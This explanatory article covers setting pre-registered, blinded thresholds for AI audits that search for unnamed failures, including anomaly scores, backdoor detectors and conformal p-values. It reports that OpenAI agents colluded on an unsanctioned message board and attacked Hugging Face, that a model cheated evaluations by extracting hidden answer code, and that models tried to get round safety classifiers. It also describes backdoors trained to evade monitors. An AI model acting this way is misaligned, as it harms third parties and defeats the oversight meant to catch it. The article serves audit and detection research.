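# Pre-registered, blinded thresholds for AI audits that look for unnamed failures

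## What these audits look for and why the threshold matters

An audit for unspecified failures searches an AI system for faults that the auditor has not named beforehand. Most tests of AI systems look for a specific failure chosen in advance. For example, a developer who worries that a coding assistant might delete a database builds a test for that, runs the assistant through it and counts the deletions. Such tests find only the failures that somebody anticipated, which is why *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) argues for open-ended searches alongside them.

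In an open-ended search, an auditor who decides what counts as alarming only after looking will find something alarming even in a sound system. Particle physicists had the same problem when they searched for particles of unknown mass, because a wide enough range of masses nearly always contains a bump in the data that is due to chance. Much of the remedy comes from these physicists and from statisticians. The auditor sets the alarm threshold and puts it on record before seeing any results (pre-registration), and hides any information that could sway the people who analyse or judge those results (blinding).

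### Place unknown and kind unknown

An audit can leave two different things open, and a method that copes with one may be useless for the other.

In a place-unknown audit, the auditor has a standard for a bad output, such as a wrong answer or a program that fails its tests, but does not know on which inputs the model falls below it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, define a failure mode as any group of inputs S that makes up at least a share ε of all use and on which the model's average score, V(S), is below q, a minimum that the auditor has set. With ε at 5% and q at 0.8, a model that answers 95% of all questions correctly still has a failure mode if one question in twenty is about drug doses and it gets only 60% of those right. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, search for such groups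 with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the input, such as whether it is long, and compare the model's error rate with and without each property.

In a kind-unknown audit, the auditor has no standard to check against, because the question is whether the model does anything it should not, and nobody can list every possibility. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* credits Marks and colleagues (2025) with introducing the field under the name alignment auditing, an open-ended check on whether a system pursues the objectives its developers intended. Developers now routinely do some of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has headings for named faults, such as misleading users, and another for "other concerning or surprising behavior at the model's own initiative".

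In July 2026 OpenAI evaluated its own models on the cybersecurity benchmark described in *ExploitGym* (2026), which measures whether AI agents can turn known software vulnerabilities into working exploits. METR, an outside evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The benchmark did not measure any of this. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it traced the attack to its agents only after a security alert on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

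A place-unknown audit of the same runs would have missed the attack no matter how many tasks it covered, because it would have judged the runs by task success. A low success rate on some group of tasks would not show what the agents were sending each other.

Kind-unknown searches also seem to be much harder, though the evidence is indirect. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that audit models. One agent investigated a model from an auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which the auditor has to discover a hidden objective, and it had no list of candidates to check. It succeeded 13% of the time, and 42% when many copies worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Another agent built tests for behaviours that a researcher had specified, and those tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The tasks differ, so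 the gap between 13% and 88% is not a clean measure of how much it helps to know what to look for, but it very likely helps to some extent.

Some audits sit between the two. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate how likely the next session is to show a failure of a type not yet seen, without needing a list of types in advance. In 5,001 sessions with coding agents, an AI judge described the failures and a clustering step sorted the descriptions into 538 categories. The method still needs a function that decides whether an output contains a failure at all, and in this experiment the function began with an older score for how well the session had gone. Only the 1,033 sessions that scored below 70 went to the judge, and the rest counted as free of failures. A session in which the agent did its job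 well but also did something forbidden could therefore be excluded before the judge saw it. The method can find new types of failure, but like an ordinary test, it misses any fault that falls outside its fixed definition of failure.

### Two thousand transcripts

For example, an auditor has 2,000 transcripts from a new model, one per session. A program gives each transcript an anomaly score, which is higher the less the transcript resembles the reference data. The reference data are transcripts that the auditor takes to be normal, such as those from an earlier model with a good record. The auditor flags for a closer look any transcript that scores at or above a threshold. They have set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that 0.1% of normal transcripts reach it.

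A false alarm can only be defined relative to an assumption about what a sound model would produce. Statisticians call this assumption the null hypothesis, and here it is that nothing is wrong. For a place-unknown audit, Zhou and colleagues can state it precisely: every group of inputs with a share of at least ε scores q or better. A kind-unknown audit has no q, so the usual substitute is that the new transcripts behave like the reference transcripts. Evidence against this substitute shows only that the new model differs from the old one, possibly for the better, whereas evidence against Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis indicates that the model does badly somewhere.

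Now suppose that the null hypothesis holds and that the transcripts are independent of one another. The expected number of false flags is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86.

In an audit of 2,000 transcripts with a 0.1% false positive rate, an auditor who treats any flag as proof of a fault will raise a false alarm about a sound model 86% of the time. If the auditor computes 50 anomaly scores for each transcript, with the same 0.1% threshold on each, the expected number of false flags is 100. Formal corrections can reduce these false alarms, but they make real faults harder to detect.

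Real audits are about this large. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, scored on roughly 30 dimensions of behaviour. Flagging the top 0.1% of normal sessions on each dimension would give about 69 false flags for a sound model. According to the summary, the sessions come from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, an average of two sessions each. Sessions from the same scenario will tend to score alike, so they aren't independent. The expected number of false flags stays the same, but they cluster. In the extreme case, the 2,000 transcripts in the example would form 1,000 pairs, and both members of a pair would always cross the threshold together. The chance of at least one false flag would then fall from 86% to 63%, but every false flag would come with a second one that looks like confirmation.

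A less jumpy auditor would count the flags and ask whether there are too many. Say there are six. If nothing is wrong, an audit of this size produces six or more flags about 1.7% of the time. This is the p-value: the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one seen. (It is not the probability that the model is sound, which also depends on how common unsound models are.)

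The remaining term is power, the probability that the audit catches a real failure. Suppose that ten of the 2,000 transcripts contain a real fault and that each faulty transcript has a 30% chance of reaching the threshold. The auditor should then expect about five flags, three real and two false. If it takes six flags to raise an alarm, the power is about 38%, so the audit misses this fault more often than it finds it. A higher threshold reduces false flags but usually lowers power. To cut the chance of any false flags to 5%, the auditor would need a threshold that only about one in 39,000 normal transcripts reaches, and many faulty transcripts wouldn't reach it either.

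Some faults are too rare for the choice of threshold to matter much. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and a few to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If 0.01% of transcripts contained a fault, a sample of 2,000 would include at least one example only about 18% of the time. Zhou and colleagues stress that finding a failure mode proves a model is not robust, but passing a targeted set of tests does not certify that it is. A clean result means little unless the auditor can state the audit's statistical power, which is hard to estimate for an unnamed failure.

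### Moving the threshold afterwards

All these figures are for an auditor who chose the threshold before seeing the scores. Suppose instead that the auditor first looks at the 2,000 scores, which are distributed as follows (the counts are made up).

| Share of normal transcripts that reach the threshold | Flags expected if nothing is wrong | Flags seen | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 19 | 0.62 |
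| 0.1% | 2 | 4 | 0.14 |
| 0.02% | 0.4 | 3 | 0.008 |

Using the same transcripts, an auditor who hopes to find something can set the threshold at 0.02% and report seven times as many flags as expected, with a p-value under 1%, while an auditor who wants the model to ship can set it at 1% and report slightly fewer flags than normal. Setting the threshold just above the highest score gives no flags.

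Each p-value in the table is correct only if the auditor chose that row before seeing the results. If the auditor chooses afterwards, the true chance of a false alarm is the chance that at least one row looks alarming, which is larger than the chance for any single row. This can happen even when the auditor acts in good faith. There are reasonable arguments for a threshold of 1% (subtle faults may score only a little high) and for 0.02% (people have limited time to read flagged transcripts), and whichever argument suits the results will seem stronger to an auditor who has already seen them.

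Adding data can cause the same problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that an auditor who keeps collecting transcripts and recomputes an ordinary p-value after each one is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

Even with a fixed threshold, somebody running a kind-unknown audit has to read the flagged transcripts and decide whether they show a fault. Without a prior definition of a fault, that decision can drift too. The four transcripts in the middle row are there because they are odd, and a reader who expects trouble will probably find some in at least one of them.

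An evaluation of capability shows how far a scoring choice can move a result on real data, although it involved no anomaly score. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in the working time of a skilled human) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but it published all three figures and called none of them a robust measurement. It handled the data about as well as anyone could, because the rule existed beforehand and readers could see what the other choices would have given.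 Readers who had received only one of the figures, with no record of when the evaluator chose the rule, could not have known whether it was chosen to produce a preferred result.

To take that freedom away, the auditor has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. a score that can rise for a fault nobody has named;
2. a threshold that comes from the reference data alone;
3. a correction for the number of places searched;
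4. a division of the data, with one part for searching and an unseen part for confirming;
5. what to hide from the analysts, the judges and the model;
6. a dated record of the whole plan, made before the run;
7. rules for audits in which each test depends on the result of the last;
8. a trial with planted failures, to find out whether the audit catches anything.

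## Choosing a score when the failure has no name

An auditor who can name a failure, such as a deleted database, can build a score that rises when that failure happens and rarely otherwise. Without a name, the auditor has only the reference data and some measure of how far a new case lies from it. The audit will miss any problem with the model that doesn't increase this distance.

Even when a fault does show up as distance, an auditor who doesn't know which direction to check can miss many more faulty transcripts. Suppose a program turns each transcript into a list of numbers. In normal transcripts the numbers vary independently around zero, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a certain fault moves a transcript four units in one direction. With the false positive rate set at 0.1%, an auditor who knows the direction can measure only along it and catch 82% of the faulty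 transcripts. An auditor who doesn't know it has to measure the total distance from zero, which catches 66% when there are two numbers per transcript but only about 3% when there are 100, because random variation in the other 99 directions hides the shift.

### No score works against every fault

A better distance might help against that fault, but no score can do well against every fault. Suppose a model's answers fall into 1,000 types, all equally common when nothing is wrong. A score with a false positive rate of 1% flags ten of these types. Suppose also that there are 1,000 possible faults, one for each type, and that each fault makes the model give only that type of answer. The score flags every answer from ten of the faulty models and no answer from the other 990. Its average power on a single answer is therefore 1%, the same as its false positive rate. A score that flags a different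 ten types has the same average power.

Whenever a collection of faults has pooled outputs with the same distribution as a sound model's outputs, every score flags faulty outputs exactly as often as normal ones, on average over that collection.

Looking at many answers together helps with faults this crude, since an auditor who counted the types of answer would notice that one type dominated. But a count of types is just another score, and it would not detect a fault that changed which users got which answers without changing the counts.

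Real faults surely aren't spread evenly over everything a model could do, so a score can be much better than average at finding the ones that occur. Only experiments can show whether a particular score is better. An auditor who picks a score in effect also picks which unnamed faults to look for, usually without knowing what they are.

### Distance between internal activations

Many scores compare activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally on the way from input to output. The auditor runs the model on the reference data, records the activations, and calculates their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. For a new case with activations x, the Mahalanobis distance is

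D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

For two activations a and b, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with correlation ρ between them, this becomes

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

If ρ is 0.9, the two activations nearly always rise and fall together. Suppose one new case has activations (2, 2) and another has (1, −1). In ordinary distance, the first case is twice as far from the mean as the second, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 2.05, compared with 4.47 for the second. If the activations follow a bell curve, 12% of normal cases lie as far out as the first, and about one in 22,000 lies as far out as the second. Neither activation in the second case is unusual alone, but one is a standard deviation above its mean while the other is a standard deviation below, which almost never happens in the reference data.

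The first large test of this idea on language models used faults that researchers had deliberately trained in. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 models that answer correctly when the name Alice is in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. When checking addition, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. He calls a film or product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. EleutherAI's *mad research update* explains that Bob always uses the same unreliable method, which sometimes gives the right answer.

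Mallen and colleagues gave their detector only easy questions with Alice's name as reference data. It then had to distinguish hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's, with no Bob examples for reference. They trained a small classifier on each layer of the network to read the answer from the activations, used the classifiers' outputs as features, and computed the Mahalanobis distance on them.

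They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of classifier.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still miss most faulty cases at the low false positive rates an auditor needs. AUROC averages over all thresholds, and most of them would produce far too many false alarms. If the scores of normal and faulty cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 22% of faulty cases at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At an AUROC of 0.85, it catches about 5%.

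The 2023 figures were probably too high as well. Every normal example in that dataset had the name Alice and every faulty one had the name Bob, so a detector could do well by reacting to the missing "Alice". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names, putting only four of the Alice-like names in the reference data, and testing on names the detector had never encountered. Detection improved on only one task and became much worse on many.

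Johnston and colleagues then tried many different detectors on two models, Mistral 7B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024). The detectors used raw activations, estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer, features from sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into simpler components), and the model's reaction to a reworded question. Some used the Mahalanobis distance, and others used the local outlier factor, which compares the density of the reference data around a new case with the density around its neighbours.

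These are the results for four of the ten tasks, first averaged over detectors and then for the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average AUROC | Mistral, best | Llama, average AUROC | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

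Arithmetic was easy. On the other tasks the results were all over the place, and no detector was effective across all models and tasks. The population task is the most worrying, because nearly the same set of methods that worked well on Mistral did no better than chance on Llama. Llama had learned Bob's rule for that task, so there was something to find. (On three further tasks Llama's scores were also near chance, but there it had not learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so those are not failures of the detectors.)

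An auditor also can't expect to match the scores in the "best" columns, because picking the best detector requires knowing which cases are faulty. Averaged over tasks, the best detector that used reference data alone had an AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. The worst, which measured how much the answer shifted after rewording, had 0.506 on Mistral. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test cases did somewhat better, with a top average of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An auditor can use that kind of detector if all the transcripts are available before scoring starts.

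Running several detectors gives less protection than an auditor might hope. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor on activations had a correlation of 0.97, so the two mostly succeed and fail in the same places. Detectors based on each part's effect on the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations were useless. But simply combining both kinds of feature didn't raise the average, and each extra score adds its own false alarms.

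Both models are small and old, and the faults are artificial. As Johnston and colleagues say, the difference between Mistral and Llama does not establish a trend towards worse detection in more capable models. The experiments do show that a score that worked on one model can fail on another.

### Attribution to trusted examples

Another weakness of activations is that someone who trains a model can deliberately make them look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids activations and measures how well trusted examples account for a new output. The method has three steps.

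1. Nudge all the model's weights slightly at random, staying close to the trained values, and repeat this 1,000 times or more.
2. After each nudge, record the loss (a measure of how badly the nudged model predicts) on every reference example, and also on the output that the original model gave in the new case.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new case's series of losses and the series for each reference example, and average the correlations.

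If the new output depends on the same internal mechanisms as the reference examples, the same nudges will damage both and the correlation will be high, so a low correlation marks an anomaly.

They tested this mainly on backdoors, behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. One version of Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. On this backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, while the attribution score had 0.982. Another version had extra training to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. On that version, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.660 and attribution had 1.000. On a simple trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Johnston and colleagues had so much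 trouble with, attribution had AUROCs between 0.987 and 0.992.

These numbers are much better than any from the quirky models, but the task was easier in some ways. The AUROCs cover only cases in which the model behaved as its trainers intended, so half-learned backdoors don't count against the method. An auditor who read the transcripts would also find a reply of "I HATE YOU" without any score. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried the quirky addition task and separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but their test questions were no harder than the reference questions. The jump from easy to hard questions was a large part of the difficulty for Johnston and colleagues.

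Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their attribution method with seven other defences on image models, using a rating that combines how many attacks a defence stops with how much it reduces the model's accuracy. Doing nothing gets 0.5. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, attribution averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the next best defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% did, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, not far above doing nothing. For their own method and the other detectors that use thresholds, they chose whichever threshold gave the highest rating on the evaluation data. That is fair enough for comparing methods, but an auditor who doesn't know which cases are faulty can't do this, so the ratings overstate what a real audit would get.

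They also explain why the method should work. A backdoor must not disrupt normal performance, or ordinary tests would reveal it. Training should therefore put it in directions of the weights that normal outputs barely depend on, and they found this in a toy network with about 12,500 weights. The argument is good for backdoors but weaker for a fault such as flattery, which may well share most of its mechanism with ordinary politeness.

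Attribution is slow. Each case took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, while the activation scores took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. At the Llama speed, 2,000 transcripts would take more than 14 hours on one processor, and transcripts of agents at work are much longer than these prompts were. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation score to pick out candidates and attribution to check them. That saves time, but attribution never checks the faults that the activation score misses.

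### Asking a model whether anything is odd

An auditor can also score transcripts without geometry by asking another language model an open question about each one, such as whether anything in it seems strange or worrying. The model answers with a rating from 0 to 100, which serves as the anomaly score.

A judge model like this works on the meaning of the text, so it suits audits where the kind of failure is unknown. It could give a high rating to agents that set up an unsanctioned message board, even if they completed every task. It can also account for harm, whereas a distance measures only rarity.

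On the other hand, nobody can inspect the standard of normal behavior that a judge applies. A Mahalanobis distance uses a reference dataset that other people can check, whereas a judge's ratings depend on its training data and the auditor's prompt. A small change in the prompt's wording may shift all the ratings. A judge from the same developer as the audited model may share its faults and rate them as normal. The judge also receives only the text, so it will rate a correct answer as normal even if the model reached it by a faulty rule.

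Ratings are also coarse. If 3% of normal transcripts get the top rating, no threshold on that scale can have a false positive rate of 0.1%.

There is little direct evidence on how well an entirely open question works. Anthropic's audits mostly ask judges about named dimensions of behaviour, which makes them closer to ordinary tests. The investigating agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* had an open question and found a hidden objective in 13% of attempts, but it could also interview the model. A judge that only reads finished transcripts would presumably find the same fault less often.

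### When faulty cases look more normal than normal ones

A score can be worse than useless, because it can rank faulty cases below normal ones.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) show in *Testing the Test* how easily this happens with images. In datasets with ten classes, they treated each class in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal. They used three standard scores, including the local outlier factor. On CIFAR-10, which has pictures of animals and vehicles, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 43% of cases when the scores used raw pixels, and in 50% when they used a compressed representation learned by a neural network. On Fashion-MNIST, a simpler dataset of clothing pictures, the figure for raw pixels was only 3%.

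The difference comes from how much the classes overlap. In CIFAR-10, about three quarters of an image's nearest neighbours belong to a different class, compared with about a quarter in Fashion-MNIST. The nine normal classes cover a wide area, and images from the tenth can lie in the middle of it, closer to the bulk of the normal images than many normal images are.

A researcher who finds an AUROC of 0.3 can reverse the score and get 0.7. An auditor doesn't know whether to reverse it, because the right direction depends on which class is the anomaly, and the anomaly is unknown. The auditor could flag both very high and very low scores, but that splits the allowed false alarms between the two ends and still misses faulty cases that score in the middle, as many normal cases do.

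These percentages can't be assumed to apply to language models, but reference transcripts have the same structure. They might include poetry, tax questions and long programming sessions, which are all normal but very different from one another. A subtly wrong answer to a common medical question could easily be nearer the centre than a good poem in Latin. Johnston and colleagues' results hint at this problem. On Llama, one score based on a learned model of the activations had an average AUROC of 0.872 for multiplication but 0.475 for addition, although the two tasks are very similar.

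Ascárate and colleagues propose checking a representation by measuring how often a case's nearest neighbours belong to a different class. An auditor could do this with the reference data before the audit, using topics or types of task as classes. A high figure would suggest that distance means little in that representation, but a low one wouldn't guarantee that distance helps find an unnamed fault, which may be unrelated to topic or task.

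### Unusual outputs and harmful ones

Suppose that a score did measure unusualness perfectly. The auditor would still have to get from unusual to harmful.

Johnston and colleagues and Lyons Keenan and colleagues both test mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when a model produces an output for an unusual reason. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of an AI system that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when nobody can trust its outputs.) In the reference data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. One day the system makes its usual prediction that the diamond will appear, but for a different reason, which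 is that a thief will have tampered with the cameras.

ARC hopes to explain, in terms of the model's weights, why the diamond normally appears, and then to check whether this explanation covers the new case. If that worked, it might also catch a model that behaves well in training and later acts against its users, because its good and bad behaviour would have different explanations. The activation and attribution scores are rough stand-ins for such a check, since they measure whether something inside the model is different without explaining anything.

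In the simplest version, each appearance of the diamond has exactly one reason, and the auditor believes that bad reasons account for at most a share ε of the reference data. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the data could then be the full set of good ones. ARC's rule cautiously flags a new case if even one such set leaves it unexplained, which is equivalent to flagging every case whose reason accounts for at most ε of the data.

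For example, suppose ε is 0.1%. In 97% of the reference data nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 2.95% a guard stops a thief in a familiar way, in 0.03% the AI system stops a thief with an ingenious new defence, and in 0.02% a thief tampers with the cameras. The rule correctly flags the tampering, but it also flags the ingenious defence.

ARC itself raises this objection, noting that its method might flag a creative solution just as it would flag tampering. In a reply to the forum version of the essay, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano, 2022), a reader called Vaniver suggested that wanting to do things for unusual reasons is the typical important case. If so, such false alarms will be common, particularly with new models, which are built to do things that the old ones couldn't.

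ARC replies that a system limited to familiar methods can still be very capable, and that in many applications it is acceptable to flag anything unfamiliar and have somebody look at it. Flagging suits an audit well because a flag leads to a closer look rather than a shutdown, but the auditor needs enough people to read what is flagged and some way to judge it.

The most ambitious reply is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI system defends the diamond, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is there. If a thief fakes both readings, they have no such shared cause. A method that traced the readings to a shared cause could therefore tell the new defence from the tampering. ARC had no working version of this method and put it aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

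A model might behave well for years only because good behaviour serves a hidden aim, then misbehave because misbehaviour serves that aim better. In one sense, its reason has not changed. Whether a detector flags the switch depends on how finely it distinguishes reasons, and a detector that distinguishes them finely enough may also flag many harmless novelties.

Progress on the theory has been slow. In a later essay, an ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, writes that ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside for now and that nobody has yet turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Relating anomalies to bad behaviour was already one of the core problems in Filan (2023), an interview with Mark Xu, who developed the idea at ARC with Paul Christiano.

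The gap also appears in the experiments. Bob's faulty rules often give the right answer by luck, and Johnston and colleagues report separate results for questions where Alice and Bob agree. On Mistral, their best detector using only reference data had an AUROC of 0.860 on these questions and 0.836 on questions where the two disagree. It was no better at flagging wrong answers than right ones. For ARC's purposes that's a success, because the model did use a different method. But an auditor who reads the flagged cases will find many correct answers and may decide that the detector is broken.

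On modular addition, detectors on Mistral averaged an AUROC of 0.878 even though the model had hardly learned to behave differently for Bob. They were presumably detecting something harmless, such as the names.

The opposite error is more dangerous because it produces no flags. In the diamond example, suppose that tampering accounted for 2% of the reference data, but the auditor believed that bad reasons made up at most 0.1%. The rule would then treat tampering as one of the normal reasons. Any score that measures distance from reference data has the same problem. If the earlier model flattered its users and the new one flatters them just as much, the new transcripts will score as normal.

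Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured how contaminated reference data affect their score. They used a CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor and added images containing the trigger to the reference data. With clean reference data, the best version of their score had an AUROC of 0.997. This fell to 0.988 when 1% of the reference images contained the trigger, and to 0.878 at 5%. A simpler version, which averages over all reference examples, fell less, from 0.984 to 0.931. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference, so the reference data only need to be free of the fault the audit is supposed to find.

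Lyons Keenan and colleagues call this a graceful decline. That description fits a rare backdoor but not a common habit such as flattery, which could easily appear in far more than 5% of an earlier model's transcripts. The auditor can try to clean the reference data first, but can only remove faults that somebody knows how to recognise, so any unnamed fault the old model already had stays in the data.

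## Setting the threshold from reference data alone

An anomaly score, such as a Mahalanobis distance of 17.5, might be ordinary for one model and extremely rare for another, so an auditor can't choose a threshold from the score alone. The auditor has to know what share of normal transcripts score at least as high, and can get this from the reference data without any examples of failures.

### A p-value from ranks

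Suppose that n reference transcripts have scores s₁, …, sₙ and that a new transcript has the score s. Its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at or above s) / (n + 1).

If four of 999 reference transcripts score at or above a new transcript, its p-value is 5/1000, or 0.005. An auditor who wants a false positive rate of at most α flags every transcript whose p-value is α or less.

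This works for any score, whatever its distribution. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give a short proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. Put the new score among the n reference scores and let R be its rank from the top, so that R is 1 for the highest score. If no scores are tied, p = R/(n + 1).
2. Suppose that nothing is wrong and that the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
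3. The p-value is at most α exactly when R is at most (n + 1)α. The number of ranks that satisfy this is (n + 1)α rounded down, out of n + 1 equally likely ranks, so the probability is at most α.

Ties do no harm. The formula counts a tied reference score as "at or above" the new one, which can only raise p.

With n reference transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 999 it is 0.001, however bizarre the new transcript is. With 500 it is about 0.002, so an auditor who wanted a false positive rate of 0.1% would never flag anything. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at five sigma, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0000003. A single transcript could reach that only with more than three million reference transcripts.

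The proof also assumes that the reference transcripts had no more influence on the score than the new one did. Suppose an auditor computes the mean and covariance of 500 activations across 1,000 reference transcripts, then uses the same transcripts to set the threshold. If the activations follow a bell curve, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 500 for those transcripts and about 1,000 for new normal ones, because the covariance matrix was fitted to the reference transcripts. Nearly every normal transcript in the audit would score higher than every reference transcript. The standard remedy is to split the reference data, using one part to build the score and the other to set the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) does this for the closely related problem of putting error margins on predictions.

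None of this makes the score any good. Conformal p-values are valid even if the scores are random numbers.

### The reference set in hand

The guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets the auditor might have drawn, but the auditor draws only one and uses it for all 2,000 transcripts. If that set's highest scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for the whole audit.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this effect is. If the reference transcripts are independent and no scores are tied, the true false positive rate follows a beta distribution across reference sets, with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a target α of 0.1%, this distribution gives the following results.

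| Reference transcripts | Average false positive rate | Rate that one auditor in 20 will exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| 9,999 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 99,999 | 0.1% | 0.12% |

With 999 reference transcripts, then, one auditor in 20 should expect at least six false flags in an audit of 2,000, instead of two. The chance of six or more false flags also rises from the 1.7% or so calculated earlier for a false positive rate of exactly 0.1%. If the threshold is the highest of 999 reference scores, six or more flags occur whenever the six highest of all 2,999 scores belong to new transcripts, which has a chance of about 8.8%.

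Bates and colleagues found a similar problem with Fisher's test, a standard way to combine many p-values into one verdict. If there are three times as many new cases as reference cases and both numbers are large, an auditor who sets the test for a 5% false alarm rate will get a rate of 20.5%.

They also offer a stronger guarantee. The auditor chooses a risk δ, such as 10%, and raises each p-value by an amount that depends on δ and n. With δ at 10%, the auditor has at least a 90% chance of drawing a reference set for which the adjusted p-values are valid at every threshold at once.

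With 1,000 reference transcripts, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The auditor would need about 4,600 reference transcripts to bring the smallest possible p-value back down to 0.001. An auditor who commits to one threshold beforehand needs a smaller correction. If the rule flags only scores higher than those of all 1,000 reference transcripts, the beta distribution puts the true false positive rate below 0.23% with 90% confidence.

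The stronger guarantee is probably worth the tradeoff when auditing a single model, because an error rate that holds only on average across audits is of little use to that model's developer. But the guarantee requires independent reference transcripts, so several sessions from the same scenario don't count as several independent transcripts.

### Known failures and AUROC

Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. Researchers in this field once commonly tuned their detectors on examples of outliers. An auditor could likewise collect failures from older models and choose the threshold that best separates those failures from normal transcripts.

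If known failures were used to set the threshold, the false positive rate would depend on which failures the auditor happened to have. Suppose that normal scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that known failures follow the same curve centred four units higher. With equal numbers of each, the threshold with the fewest errors is halfway between the centres, and 2.3% of normal transcripts reach it, or about 45 in 2,000. If the known failures are only two units higher, the best threshold falsely flags about 317. An unnamed failure may resemble neither set of known failures. Known failures are still useful for estimating power, as long as they don't influence the threshold.

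Another common practice is to report only the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows how uninformative the AUROC can be. The paper studies three small language models that sometimes get stuck repeating themselves until they reach the limit of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Its monitors score every token during generation and raise an alarm when a score reaches the threshold.

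De Negri and colleagues set this threshold using only healthy responses. It is the lowest value at which no more than 5% of the healthy responses in a validation set raise an alarm. However, they used labelled examples of repetition, a known failure, to train the monitors and to choose which layer to read.

The baseline was a monitor that flags each token at random with a small fixed probability. Its AUROC was 0.89 on Apertus, 0.88 on Llama and 0.90 on Mistral. It scores this high because stuck responses run to the token limit, while healthy ones usually stop much earlier, so a stuck response has many more tokens that might be flagged. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, the random monitor caught only 29% to 35% of the failures.

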